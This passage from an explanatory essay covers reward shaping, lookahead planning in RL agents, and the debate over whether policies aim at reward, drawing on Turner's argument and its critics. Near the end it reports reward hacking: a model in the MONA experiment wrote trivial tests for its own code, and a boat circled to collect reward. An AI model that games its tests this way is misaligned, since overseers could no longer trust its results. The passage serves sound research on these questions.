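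A policy can learn to look ahead even when its reward is dense or its training objective is short. The chess network is one example, and the *Sokoban* agents learned to plan although they received a reward for every box. Success at a long task doesn't show that a policy looks ahead, as the five-row table illustrates. DreamerV3 collected diamonds after thousands of steps without searching explicitly during play, and only an inspection of its network could show whether the policy had learned something similar to search.

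None of these studies isolates the effect of shaping, because none compares the internals of networks trained with and without shaped rewards. All the *Sokoban* agents whose rewards are described here received the box rewards. Taufeeque and colleagues varied the penalty for standing still, which changed how the agent gained time to compute, but they did not change the box rewards. Wu, Morris and Levine varied how far ahead the training objective extended, but in language models without shaping.

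A direct test would be to train the same *Sokoban* network with and without the box rewards, then compare how far ahead the two versions plan and how well they solve the puzzles with a blocked passage. The result is hard to predict, because the reward for a quick first box could encourage greedy pushes, but the box rewards could also produce enough early successes for planning to develop at all.

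### Why good behaviour does not reveal the potential

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation*, Skalse and colleagues show that one cannot infer the potential used in potential-based shaping from an optimal policy. By the invariance theorem, an optimal policy is equally consistent with every potential, including one that is zero everywhere.

In the corridor, a far-sighted agent that walks right may have trained with no shaping, with potentials of 0.3 times the state's number, or with V* as the potential. We can't tell which from the path it takes, and its mistakes may not help either. If an agent makes errors at random, but less often when they lose more return, the frequency of each error depends on the advantages, which potentials also leave unchanged.

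This limit applies to policies that have finished learning and count the whole return. The myopic learner's first move in the corridor depended on the potential, so its behaviour does reveal something about the potential. Training records can also help, because good and bad potentials lead to different learning speeds and different early mistakes. Rewards that are not potential-based can have obvious effects on behaviour, as when the boat circled in its lagoon. It is therefore easier to detect a bad shaping reward than to determine how much a good one contributed.

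### Whether the policy aims at its reward

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a policy that looks ahead need not be aiming for reward, even though training maximised reward. In his account, reward changes the network by strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and the network need not represent reward at all.

Turner makes the question testable by defining a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. Suppose the designer of the corridor trains an agent with a reward of 0.2 for each step to the right, then adds a button in state 2 that gives a reward of 1 per press. A reward optimiser that knows about the button stays there and presses it, while a policy that has only learned to go right walks past. If that policy pressed the button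 by chance during further training, it might learn to press it again, but this would not show that it had been seeking reward before.

The argument fits how many of the policies described so far work. A policy-gradient algorithm such as PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely, and reward is usually not among the policy's inputs. But Turner later added a note that the essay addresses only methods like this, which use no model of the environment. An agent that predicts rewards with a model and picks the plan with the highest total aims at predicted reward, as Sorg's simulated bird did. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern Branwen's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

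Critics also point out that training selects for high reward, however the network achieves it. A capable policy that understands how its trainers score it could do well on many tasks by working out what earns reward on each, and training would strengthen that habit. Turner's argument shows that a policy need not aim at reward, but it can't rule out that a particular policy does. Assuming that a policy doesn't aim at reward becomes less safe the more it knows about its own training.

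It is hard to tell from reward hacking whether language models aim at reward, though some critics cite it as evidence that they already do. The programmer in the MONA experiment, which wrote ten trivial tests for its own code, may have been pursuing a high score, or training may simply have strengthened the habit of writing trivial tests. In a revaluation test, which could distinguish the two, the researchers would tell the model that trivial tests now score badly, without training it further, and watch what it writes. If it kept writing trivial tests, habit would be the better explanation. If it stopped, it might be aiming at the score, or it might just be following what it took to be an instruction.

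The dispute matters less for potential-based shaping than for a plain bonus, because under potential-based shaping an agent that counted the whole return would make the same choices whether it aimed at the shaped reward or the task's own reward.
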